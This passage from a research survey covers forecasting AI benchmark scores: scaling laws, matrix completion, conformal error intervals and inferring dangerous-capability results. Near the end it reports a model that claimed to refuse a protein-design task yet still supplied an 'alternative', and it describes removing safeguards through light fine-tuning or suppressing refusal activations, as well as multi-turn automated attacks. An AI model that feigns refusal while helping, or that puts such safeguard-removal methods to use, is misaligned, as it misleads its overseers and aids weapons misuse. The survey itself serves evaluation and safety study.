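The products add up to 11.91. Adding the formula's constant, −12.28, gives a logit of −0.37, and 1 / (1 + e^0.37) is 0.41, so the predicted score is 41%. HellaSwag has the largest weight. If the model scored 5 points lower on HellaSwag, the prediction would fall to 34%.

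For the Llama 2 family, the same curve is

logit(Y) = 2.00 log₁₀ C − 6.11

with C in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A logit of −0.37 corresponds to a C of about 740, slightly less than the 840 that Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the logit:

| Training compute (10²¹ operations) | Score on the curve |
|---|---|
| 8.4 | 1% |
| 84 (Llama 2 7B) | 9% |
| 840 (Llama 2 70B) | 44% |
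| 8,400 | 85% |

These are values on the fitted curve, not measured scores. They show how a smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. Someone who tested only the smallest and largest of these models would see scores of 1% and 85%.

### The original tests

Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, with less than 1% of the scores missing. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, and the third as mainly programming. Within each family, the first component was nearly linear in the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit).

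To test extrapolation, the researchers fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then used the curves to predict the performance of the other 30. Among those for which they had a compute figure, the strongest was Llama 3 70B, which was trained with 75 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B.

They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because small models did little better than chance and large ones did far better. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value because too many of the fitted models already had nearly perfect scores. The predictions closely matched the rise in scores on all four tasks and were much better than predictions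 from training compute alone.

The predictions were less accurate on another task, writing words in phonetic symbols. The curve correctly predicted that scores would rise but did not match the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the eight benchmarks may not cover this skill.

The researchers held out the top tenth of the models on each of two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The held-out models included GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on AgentBench. The predictions were accurate even though these models scored more than 10 points above those used for fitting. But the study had fewer than 30 models of this kind, so the top tenth was at most two or three models. When they held out the top fifth on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low.

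The researchers' best evidence comes from testing their formulas on newer models. They published the formulas in May 2024, and in September checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas still worked well on the four tasks where performance seems to jump abruptly, but the researchers called them "a bit off" on school mathematics with direct answers.

The mathematics results also show that each curve applies to only one way of testing. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to models that answered GSM8K questions directly and another to models that reasoned step by step first. At the compute of Llama 2 70B, the first curve gives 17% and the second 61%. A prediction based on direct answers would badly understate what the same model can do when prompted to reason step by step.

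### Predicting a model before anyone trains it

Observational scaling laws need the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained it. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, removed this requirement. Their method predicts each capability from the number of parameters, *s*, and the amount of training text, *t*:

capability = a + b₁ log *s* + b₂ log *t* + b₃ log *s* log *t*

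Only *a* differs between families. It represents everything that makes one developer's training more effective than another's, such as better data. The three *b* values are the same for every family, so one small model is enough to place a new family on the curves. Ruan and colleagues also gave each family its own slope, which takes at least two models to estimate and usually more. To extrapolate from compute within a single family, they typically needed at least five models, and even then, for each of two families, the extrapolation worked well on one task and badly on another.

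Polo and colleagues tested their method on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. They gave it results from only the smallest model in a family, then predicted the larger models' scores. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version that fitted every benchmark separately, so assuming a few shared capabilities did not make the predictions worse and sometimes improved them. In a separate test, the method predicted Llama 3 70B's programming score fairly accurately without using any of that model's results.

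Reasoning depended mostly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The ability to follow instructions changed far more when developers fine-tuned a model for that purpose than when they made it larger or trained it on more text. A model's size and amount of training text are therefore not enough to predict a skill that developers can add afterwards.

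### Agent forecasts for early 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) predicted the best score that any model would reach by a given date. They first compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark score directly, while others first estimated general capability. The researchers measured this capability by either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

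| Intermediate step | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |

The errors are in score points and give extra weight to large misses. Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts a model's Arena rating from its release date and then its score from that rating, because nearly all leading models have a rating but many lack the necessary benchmark scores. The method fits a straight line for the first step and a logistic curve for the second.

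They then forecast January 2026 performance on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the hacking test Cybench, and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts.

For the first two, they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities. The low forecast relied on 17 models that the researchers ran themselves with a few basic tools. The high forecast added the best published results. Elicitation can change scores a lot. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the basic tools and 62.2% with the best public system.

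| Benchmark | Forecast, low elicitation | Forecast, high elicitation | Best score at the end of 2025 | Median human forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% | 88% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 | 1.1 |

The last two columns come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reports on a survey about scores at the end of 2025. The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified overshot by 6 points, almost the same error as the human forecasters'. The low forecast can't be compared with the best score, because the best systems used much more than basic tools.

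Scores on RE-Bench rose much faster than the curve predicted. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to match human experts, a score of 1, around December 2026, but models had passed that level by the end of 2025. The human forecasters were almost exactly right. Part of the curve's error comes from comparing a low-elicitation forecast with the best result from any system. The curve's 95% range for reaching 1 was August 2025 to May 2033, which was too wide to be much use for planning.

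The forecasts for Cybench were 55% and 66%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores rose faster in 2025 than the survey's participants had collectively predicted. This compares the scores with the human forecasts, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the curve was.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted the curves almost entirely to models that predate reasoning models. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast was indeed too low for RE-Bench, but it was too high for SWE-bench Verified, where other forecasters also expected too much. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, while the best score was 74.5%.

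Two weaknesses of the method would have been hard to detect beforehand. Some of the periods used to compare the six methods were only two months long, so the low errors were weak evidence about a forecast almost a year ahead. Arena ratings also depend on which other models are competing, so a rating of 1,400 can mean something different a year later.

### Comparison with matrix completion

Most public score tables are much sparser than the one Ruan and colleagues used. Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the observational method to one such sparse table, their BenchPress matrix, and hid scores at random as in their other tests.

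| Method | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Observational scaling law, using the eight benchmarks with the most scores | 5.94 |
| Observational scaling law, after filling in the whole matrix | 12.17 |
| BenchPress | 4.63 |

The first step of the observational method needs a complete block of scores, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to fill in the missing ones before using it. Using only eight benchmarks left fewer gaps to fill, but it also left out everything else known about each model. When they filled in the whole matrix, most of the method's inputs were themselves estimates, and the error doubled.

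The third step also had too little data. A curve with three capability measures has at least four unknowns, but some benchmarks had results for as few as two models during fitting. BenchPress also estimates several numbers for each benchmark, but its penalty keeps them small when there is little evidence.

This comparison favored BenchPress, because hiding scores at random usually leaves other models of similar strength in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that the observational method is better suited to a model that is stronger than all the others and has no close equivalent in the table. They did not test that case, so we can't tell from their figures how large the observational method's advantage would be, or whether it would hold in a table with so many gaps.

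Both methods add up a few factors on the logit scale, so both can predict a score higher than any in the table. In practice, they differ mainly in their data, because Ruan and colleagues chose a small set of benchmarks that nearly every model had been run on. They also checked that weaker models' scores could be used to predict stronger models' scores. BenchPress is the safer choice for filling in a single missing score in a sparse public table. When a new model is well ahead of the rest, it makes sense to run it on a standard set of benchmarks and fit a curve, provided enough older models have scores on the target test.

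### What breaks an extrapolation

New training methods are the most obvious risk, but not all of them make predictions inaccurate. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by other models, and they scored far higher than their training compute would suggest. Predictions from benchmark scores captured this improvement, which predictions from compute alone missed, because it was visible in the benchmarks too.

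An extrapolation fails when training changes the benchmark scores and the target score by different amounts. If a developer trains a model on the benchmark questions themselves, its scores rise without a matching gain in ability, and the prediction for the harder task is too high. Training a model to work for hours with tools may raise its score on an agent task much more than its score on a knowledge test, so an agent-task prediction based on the knowledge test is too low.

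Observational scaling laws also can't distinguish between models that have reached the ceiling on every benchmark. A model with perfect scores on all eight benchmarks in the word-unscrambling formula would have a logit of 14.76 − 12.28 = 2.48, which gives a prediction of 92%, and any stronger model would get the same prediction. Ruan and colleagues note that HellaSwag and Winogrande already separate large models poorly, while MMLU and GSM8K separate small ones poorly. Combining the tests covers a wider range than any one test, but developers still have to replace the easy ones eventually.

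The target test also has a ceiling, which forecasters have to guess. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench could reach 100%. If some problems are faulty, the real ceiling is lower and a forecast near 100% will be too high.

When models score near the floor, their results provide too little evidence to locate the curve. Suppose two models take a 500-question test, and the stronger one gets 1% right. The weaker one is one unit less capable. If the curve's slope is 2, the weaker model should get 0.7 questions right on average, and if the slope is 3, it should get 0.25 right. A single run couldn't distinguish the two slopes. But for a new model two units more capable than the stronger one, the first slope predicts 36% and the second predicts 80%. Ruan and colleagues saw this problem with Persian questions, where few of the fitted models did better than guessing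 and the range of plausible predictions was wide. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt met a related problem when they used weaker models to shorten tests for stronger ones.

The hardest failure to anticipate comes from a factor on which the older models did not vary. Suppose success on a long agent task depends on general capability, S, and on the ability to keep track of a plan, T:

logit(Y) = S + 2T

If T is zero for every older model, the data fit logit(Y) = S perfectly. PCA cannot find a component for T, and regression cannot estimate its weight, because T never varies. Suppose a developer then releases a model with S = 1 and T = 1. The predicted score is 73%, but the true score is 95%. If T were −1 instead, the prediction would still be 73%, but the true score would be 27%.

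Holding out the strongest of the older models would not reveal the problem, because T is zero for them too. Kearns's argument that the general factor partly reflects model size raises the same concern, since developers can now improve models without making them larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe their two factors as a feature of the May 2026 data that may not last, and suggest watching for a third. Researchers could estimate a third factor's effect on a test only after several models that differ on that factor had been run on the test.

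## Putting an error range on an inferred score

BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points doesn't show how large its bigger errors are. Anyone checking whether a model scores below some limit needs a prediction interval, a range built to contain the true score in a stated share of cases. The intervals Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated for BenchPress are wide.

| Share of true scores the interval should contain | Width in points | Width if errors followed a bell curve |
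|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| 90% | 27.0 | 22.6 |
| 95% | 35.4 | 26.9 |

The last column shows the intervals for a bell curve with the same median error. BenchPress's real intervals are wider, especially at 95%, because a few of its errors are very large.

### From past errors to an interval

The two researchers used conformal prediction, which turns a method's past errors into a range for its next prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version:

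1. Fit the method on some of the known scores.
2. Predict the other known scores and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors and find the one that about 90% of them do not exceed.
4. Add that error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

Suppose the second step produces 19 errors. A 90% interval uses the 18th smallest, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If the new score is like the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among all 20 errors, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the original 19. This reasoning holds for any prediction method, though a poor one will give wide intervals.

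The simple version gives every prediction the same margin, even though some cells are much easier to predict than others. BenchPress therefore estimates a risk for each cell, roughly the size of error to expect there. It divides each held-out error by its cell's risk, takes the 90th percentile of these ratios, and multiplies that by the new cell's risk to get the margin. If the 90th percentile is 3, a cell with a risk of 2 gets a margin of 6 points on either side, and a cell with a risk of 7 gets 21. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the intervals on each batch of hidden scores, they used only the other batches to calculate the risks and the percentile.

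More data narrows the intervals, but only up to a point. On 23 benchmarks with plenty of scores, the median width of an 80% interval was 32.3 points with five models' scores revealed, 25.3 with ten, 23.3 with 15 and 23.0 with 20. In each case, the intervals contained almost exactly 80% of the true scores.

### A prediction close to a limit

Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if it scores below 50 on a hacking test, and BenchPress predicts a score of 45. A 27-point interval around 45 runs from 31.5 to 58.5, so the developer can't conclude that the model is below the limit. For an interval that wide to fall entirely below 50, the prediction would have to be below 36.5.

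The developer may care only about the upper end. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, the true score will exceed the top of an 80% interval only 10% of the time. But the top of the interval here is 54.8, which is still too high.

The prediction does provide some evidence. Slightly less than half of BenchPress's errors are larger than 5 points. If half of those are underestimates, a model predicted to score 45 will actually score above 50 almost a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable when choosing a programming assistant, where a mistake does little harm.

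### What 90% coverage leaves out

The 90% is an average over all cells, so coverage can be much lower in a small group of them. Suppose safety tests account for 5% of the cells, and the intervals contain the true score for only half of those. Overall coverage will still be 90% if the intervals contain 92.1% of the other scores. Even if the intervals contained none of the safety scores, 94.7% coverage of the other cells would keep the overall figure at 90%.

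This has happened with predictions about Alzheimer's disease. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), one conformal method had too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups. A method that adjusts for each subgroup fixed the problem, but its intervals for rare clinical subgroups were 1.68 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

The most direct remedy is to calculate a separate interval for each group from that group's own errors. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) warns that the results can be unstable when a group has few cases. A single safety benchmark may have too few cases to calculate an interval. The rule in the third step needs at least nine held-out errors for a 90% interval, and with exactly nine it picks the largest. BenchPress accepts benchmarks with scores for as few as eight models, so some of its benchmarks could have too few errors for their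 own 90% interval. Grouping several safety tests would provide more errors, but the result would again be an average over tests that may behave differently.

No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. Coverage can vary between models, and for the few models BenchPress predicts worst, far more than a tenth of the intervals may miss the true score.

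Conformal prediction also assumes that the new score is like the held-out ones. A missing score may differ because developers choose what to publish, or because the model is stronger than any in the table. *Conformalized matrix completion* (2023) addresses part of this problem by giving more weight to errors on rarely tested kinds of cell, so that the held-out errors better represent the missing ones. The weights depend on how likely each cell is to have a score. When researchers have to estimate that likelihood, the guaranteed coverage falls as their estimates get worse.

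BenchPress's intervals do not use such weights. They would be hard to choose because a developer may decide whether to publish a score based on the score itself.

### Finding the most reliable estimates

BenchPress's risk estimates can also help users decide which predictions to trust. A small neural network trained on held-out cells predicts the size of each error.

One sign of higher risk is that different methods predict very different scores. The researchers checked for this by predicting each score with BenchPress's method at three penalty strengths and with 12 other methods that can fill every cell.

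The other is how well the matrix supports the inferred score, which depends on things like how many scores the model and the benchmark have and how closely other models and benchmarks match them.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted the hidden scores by risk and measured the error on the safest ones.

| Cells kept, starting with the lowest risk | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| All | 4.63 |
| 60% | 3.10 |
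| 40% | 2.51 |
| 20% | 1.83 |

The risk estimates clearly separate easier predictions from harder ones. But some low-risk predictions are probably easy because the models all score about the same. If every model scores between 93 and 97 on a benchmark, any guess in that range will be within 4 points of the true score, and knowing the score doesn't help much in choosing between models.

Using both kinds of evidence barely narrowed the intervals. The 90% interval was 27.0 points wide with both, 27.4 with disagreement alone and 29.2 with matrix support alone. Agreement between methods can also mislead, because they all use the same table.

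BenchPress can also show the risk as a trust probability, the chance that an estimate is within a chosen number of points of the true score. It calculates this by grouping held-out cells with similar risks and counting how many of their estimates were that close. The researchers describe the whole reliability system as a practical add-on and say that better-grounded measures of uncertainty are still an open problem.

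### Ranking models instead of scoring them

BenchPress's estimates order 83.8% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy depends on how far apart the two models' true scores are.

| Smallest gap between true scores | Pairs in the right order | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

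About 77% of the pairs had true scores at least five points apart, so most comparisons were fairly easy. When the gap was under five points, BenchPress got the order right only about 56% of the time. This is a rough estimate because it treats the accuracy figures, which are medians across benchmarks, as percentages of all pairs.

The gaps in the table are between true scores, which someone relying on an estimate does not have. If BenchPress predicts a five-point lead for one model, the true lead may be smaller, or the other model may be ahead, so the 92.1% is not the probability that a predicted five-point lead is real.

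### Running a small sample

Running part of the test can be more informative than predicting the score. If a model would get 45% of a large benchmark right, testing it on about 37 randomly chosen questions gives a 90% interval roughly 27 points wide, the same width as BenchPress's. Testing it on about 270 questions would narrow the interval to 5 points either side, so its upper end would be at 50%.

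Predictions can reduce the number of questions needed. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, run a new model on a random sample of prompts and use matrix completion to predict its score on every prompt. The matrix has a column for each prompt instead of each benchmark, and most of its data comes from older models. The estimate of the full score is

estimate = S − (P_sample − P_all)

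where S is the model's average measured score on the sample, P_sample is its average predicted score on the same prompts, and P_all is its average predicted score on the whole benchmark. The part in brackets is called a control variate, meaning a quantity with an average of zero that helps to cancel out noise.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts and the model answers 100 of them, scoring 52%. The predictions average 60% on the sample and 55% on the whole benchmark, which suggests that the sample was 5 points easier than the whole. The estimated score on the whole benchmark is therefore 52 − (60 − 55) = 47%.

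The predictions in this example are 8 points too high on the sample, but a constant error does not change the estimate. If every prediction rose by another 10 points, P_sample and P_all would both rise by 10 and the estimate would still be 47%. Over many random samples, P_sample averages out to P_all. The correction therefore averages zero, so even poor predictions do not bias the estimate.

This works only if the prediction for a sampled prompt doesn't use the model's own result on that prompt. Fisch and colleagues split the sample into groups and predict each group's results from the other groups.

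Simply filling in the 900 missing results with predictions would be much worse. The predictions average 54.4%, and combining them with the 100 real results gives 54.2%, so most of the 8-point error remains. In the experiments by Fisch and colleagues, this approach sometimes produced a larger error than ignoring the predictions, and its intervals contained the true score less often than they should.

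Poor predictions can still add noise to the corrected estimate, so the researchers multiply the correction by a weight that is close to zero when the predictions are useless. With a large enough sample, the result is never less precise than the plain average. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) explains that the best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by 36% and makes the interval 20% narrower, while a correlation of 0.3 makes the interval only about 5% narrower.

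Fisch and colleagues tested their method on five datasets covering instruction following, general knowledge, answering questions from sources, translation and programming. When the new model answered only a small share of the prompts, the intervals were on average more than 20% narrower than those from the plain average, and more than 30% narrower on the source-based questions. The 90% intervals contained the true score close to 90% of the time, even when the sample was less than a fifth of the benchmark.

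With a 20% narrower interval, the earlier example would need about 170 questions instead of 270. The savings shrink as the sample grows, because fewer prompts remain to be predicted. When half of the prompts were sampled, the intervals were typically 10% to 20% narrower. The method needed about 45% of the prompts to match the precision of a plain average over 60% of them.

The choice of older models also matters. In a test with half the prompts answered, randomly chosen older models helped more than the highest-scoring ones, and the lowest-scoring ones helped least. The intervals remained valid in every case. For comparing two new models, giving both the same prompts worked best, because an unusually easy or hard sample then affected both scores.

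A very small sample of answers can improve on prediction alone. When Helm and colleagues combined a model's answers to eight questions per benchmark with their text-based predictions, the average error was 7.3 points on HELM and 5.0 on Every Eval Ever. Both errors were lower than those from the eight answers alone, and lower than those of any method they tested in a separate experiment that used no answers from the target test.

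To use CollabEval, testers need older models' results on individual prompts, which many leaderboards do not publish. They also need access to the new model.

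## Inferring dangerous-capability results

If a model's abilities in biology, chemistry, hacking and working autonomously rise with its general capability, ordinary benchmark scores could replace some dangerous-capability tests. The evidence comes from knowledge questions, agent tasks, and trials that measure how much a model helps people, but few models have public scores on any of these.

| Type of test | Example | Models with public scores |
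|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | WMDP, biology questions | 29 in the data that Spagliardi and colleagues used |
| Agent tasks | METR's software tasks | About 26 in Epoch AI's comparison with its capability index |
| Agent tasks | CyberGym | At least 8 in BenchPress |
| Agent tasks | A private web-hacking test by the company XBOW | 6 |
| Trials with people | The eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices | None for any single model |

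### The shared upward trend

Models' scores in different subjects tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If a model's score on a mathematics test predicts its score on a programming test almost as well as its score on another mathematics test, it should also give some idea of the model's skill in biology or hacking.

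Government tests show the same pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models completed 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. Over the same period, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%, and models overtook PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

But two abilities can rise together over the years without being closely related. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations are higher when a benchmark covers models from a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Hacking and biology scores would both have risen between 2023 and 2025 even if the new model that was best at hacking each month was only average at biology. To estimate a new model's score on one ability from its score on another,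 we need to know how closely the two scores are correlated among models released at about the same time.

### Knowledge questions

Scores on knowledge questions should be the easiest dangerous-capability results to infer, because a model learns hazardous facts from much the same texts as the rest of its science. They are also the least informative about real danger. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI describes WMDP as textbook-like and prefers the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems that virologists usually learn to solve in the lab.

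SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test, publishes results for models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures. It runs every model with identical settings and combines the results into a biology index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Its announcement includes no test of how well general capability predicts the biology scores, so the error of such a prediction is unknown.

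SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 suggests that newer models do not lead on every biology test. SecureBio tested a version of the model before its release in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. It scored 52.0% on the virology test, higher than any other model and every human expert who had taken it. On a test of very rare expert knowledge, it scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it was willing to answer. However, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of that test and would score about 48% if refusals counted as wrong answers. The ranking of the two models on this test therefore depends on how the testers treat refusals.

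### Hacking and autonomy tasks

CyberGym is the only dangerous-capability benchmark in the May BenchPress matrix, and its scores rise with the general factor, as do those of the other 132 benchmarks. On the second factor, Zeng and Papailiopoulos list it among the five benchmarks furthest towards competition mathematics and web research, at the opposite end from programming. This placement is strange for a test that involves reading code and making it crash, and may be partly an artefact of the estimated scores used to compute the factors. If BenchPress relied on this pattern, it would tend to lower its CyberGym estimate for a model that leans towards programming, even though such a model is probably more likely to be good at hacking.

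Epoch AI's Cyber ECI uses many more tests. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led both this index and Epoch AI's general capability index, with 171 for hacking and 169 for general capability, according to *The Epoch Brief*. The similar scores are weak evidence that hacking and general capability are linked, because Epoch AI scales its subject indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Epoch AI's description of the cyber index does not include an error estimate for predicting a model's hacking scores from its general capability.

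The index shows that hacking ability can jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April, about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). Most of its benchmarks measured whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and Epoch AI found less clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. Part of the jump may reflect higher general capability, so the jump is stronger evidence against predicting hacking ability from release dates than against predicting it from other scores.

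Epoch AI also used the index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and modify. The best open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. That is between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), so Epoch AI estimated that open models trail by six to seven months, though it noted that some scores come from only a few tests. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, earlier open models trailed by four to seven months.

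The gap varies between tests, which a single figure doesn't show. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5 and came out seven months before V4-Pro. Inferring the second result from the first would have overestimated DeepSeek's model. AISI has only a few of these simulated networks and treats results on them as weaker evidence. It also says its hacking results don't support inferences about other capabilities.

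### Predicting time horizons

The usual measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Task length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR also reports a stricter version that requires 80% success.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested whether general capability, estimated by combining many benchmarks, predicts a model's time horizon. The researchers fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest, where the R² was 0.85. Single benchmarks were considerably worse predictors, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average, even though it also tests software work.

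A good fit to the logarithm can still leave large errors in hours. The fitted line is

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

where *C* is capability on the paper's own scale. GPT-5 is 0.14 above o3 on that scale, and a difference of 0.14 makes the predicted time horizon 68% longer. A small error in capability has the same effect.

Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. The blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted this version to METR's results, with an R² above 0.99 for the 50% time horizon, and predicted that Mythos Preview would have an 80% time horizon of 5.5 hours. METR then measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the prediction was 77% too high. The follow-up, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, argues that this comparison can't settle whether the method works, because METR tested an earlier version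 of the model than the one Anthropic scored. It also lowered the prediction to 4.6 hours, because Anthropic had apparently recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' time horizons for hacking were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the time horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

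The February estimate had looked stable because leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check could show whether the trend depended on one of the older models, but not whether the next model would follow it. AISI also had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer use its tests to measure how far ahead the model was.

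### Trials with people

Trials of how much a model helps people are too scarce for matrix completion. BenchPress requires at least eight models per benchmark, so researchers would need eight separate trials like the eight-week one, each with its own participants.

The alternative is to infer a model's effect on people from its test scores. This has some support. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models were more useful than PhD-level experts for troubleshooting. But a test score measures only the model's answers, and a novice also has to notice a problem, describe it accurately, and carry out the advice by hand. Without results from several models, researchers can't estimate how much a ten-point difference in a virology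 score would change what novices achieve.

### Ability and willingness

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that it refuses to use it. Suppose a model could answer 80% of hazardous questions correctly but complies with only 10% of requests. If it is equally likely to refuse easy and hard questions, it gives a correct answer to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 8%, of them. A weaker model that is more willing to answer can score higher:

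| | Ability | Compliance | Score | Score if it never refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but cautious model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Weaker but willing model | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The first model appears safer, but it would be far more dangerous in the hands of anyone who found a way around its refusals. A model that complied with requests but had very little ability could also have scored 8%.

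Refusals also distort inference for other models. Ordinary benchmarks mostly measure ability, because models rarely refuse their questions. If the strongest models tested refuse a hazardous test's questions, their low scores make the test appear only loosely related to general capability. A method that learns from those scores will underestimate how a strong model that complies would score.

Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens, so SecureBio also reports scores on only the questions that a model answers. These scores could overstate a model's ability if the questions it answers are easier than the rest. A model can also state a refusal and still give help. In one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it went on to describe an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

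Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured ability and willingness separately in open-weight models. They measured ability by accuracy on WMDP, counting whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused in its reply. To measure willingness, they had one language model generate 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, and another judge whether each reply complied. They multiplied the two results to estimate "effective dangerous capability".

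They then removed the safeguards and measured again. One method trained the model on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The other altered the model's internal values, without training, to suppress the pattern associated with refusing. The safety gap is the difference between the measurements taken before and after the safeguards were removed.

The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, and found that the gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size. Removing safeguards makes a model comply more often, which raises the score more when the model is more able. If compliance rises from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, the gap is 0.8 times the model's ability. For an open-weight model, the score with safeguards intact is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, and the score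 without them should follow general capability more closely.

The product is only a rough estimate, because its two factors come from different questions and a model that guesses on WMDP still gets 25% right. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed three things separately in 12 commercial models: knowledge of chemical and biological hazards, resistance to an automated attacker that adapts its requests over several turns, and how usable the harmful content is when a model complies. They measured knowledge with an item response model and used a language model to judge the other two.

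The correlations between knowledge, resistance and the usability of harmful answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the models that resisted best did not give less usable answers when they complied. Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every family of models, while resistance improved in only some. The usability of harmful answers varied by no more than 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. So only knowledge clearly followed the general trend.

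Twelve models are too few to measure these correlations precisely. By a standard approximation, even the correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.86. The language model's scores were also 18 to 24 points higher than those of three human experts, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models. Some of the resistance came from filters outside the models, which silently dropped as many as 78.6% of requests to one service. Such filters can change overnight even if the model stays the same.

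### The effect of elicitation

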